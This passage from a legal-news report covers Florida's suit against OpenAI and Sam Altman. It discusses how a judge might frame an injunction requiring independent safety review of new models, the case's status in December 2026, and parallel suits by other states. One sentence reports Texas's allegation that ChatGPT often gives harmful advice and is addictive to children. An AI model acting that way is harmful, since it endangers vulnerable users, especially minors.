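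Any order on new models would also have to specify who counts as an independent reviewer, what the reviewer must check and how much risk is acceptable. Florida's procedural rules require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail. A state trial judge would in effect have to write a safety standard for advanced AI, with help only from the two sides and their experts.

### Where the case stood in December 2026

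Digital Policy Alert's tracker, *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026), still listed the motion as "under deliberation" in mid-November and showed no later event. By early December there was no public report of a hearing, a ruling or an appeal. The losing side can appeal the judge's decision on the injunction to the Sixth District Court of Appeal in Lakeland without waiting for a trial.

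The attorneys general of eight other states, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, announced their own suits on 14 October. Many of their accusations resemble those that states had settled with Meta in August, according to Bernard and Hendrix. Texas also sued OpenAI and Altman in state court in October, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, Law360 reported in *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Including Florida, ten states have brought cases. If several of their courts set different conditions for developing the same model, OpenAI would have a much stronger argument for a single national rule.
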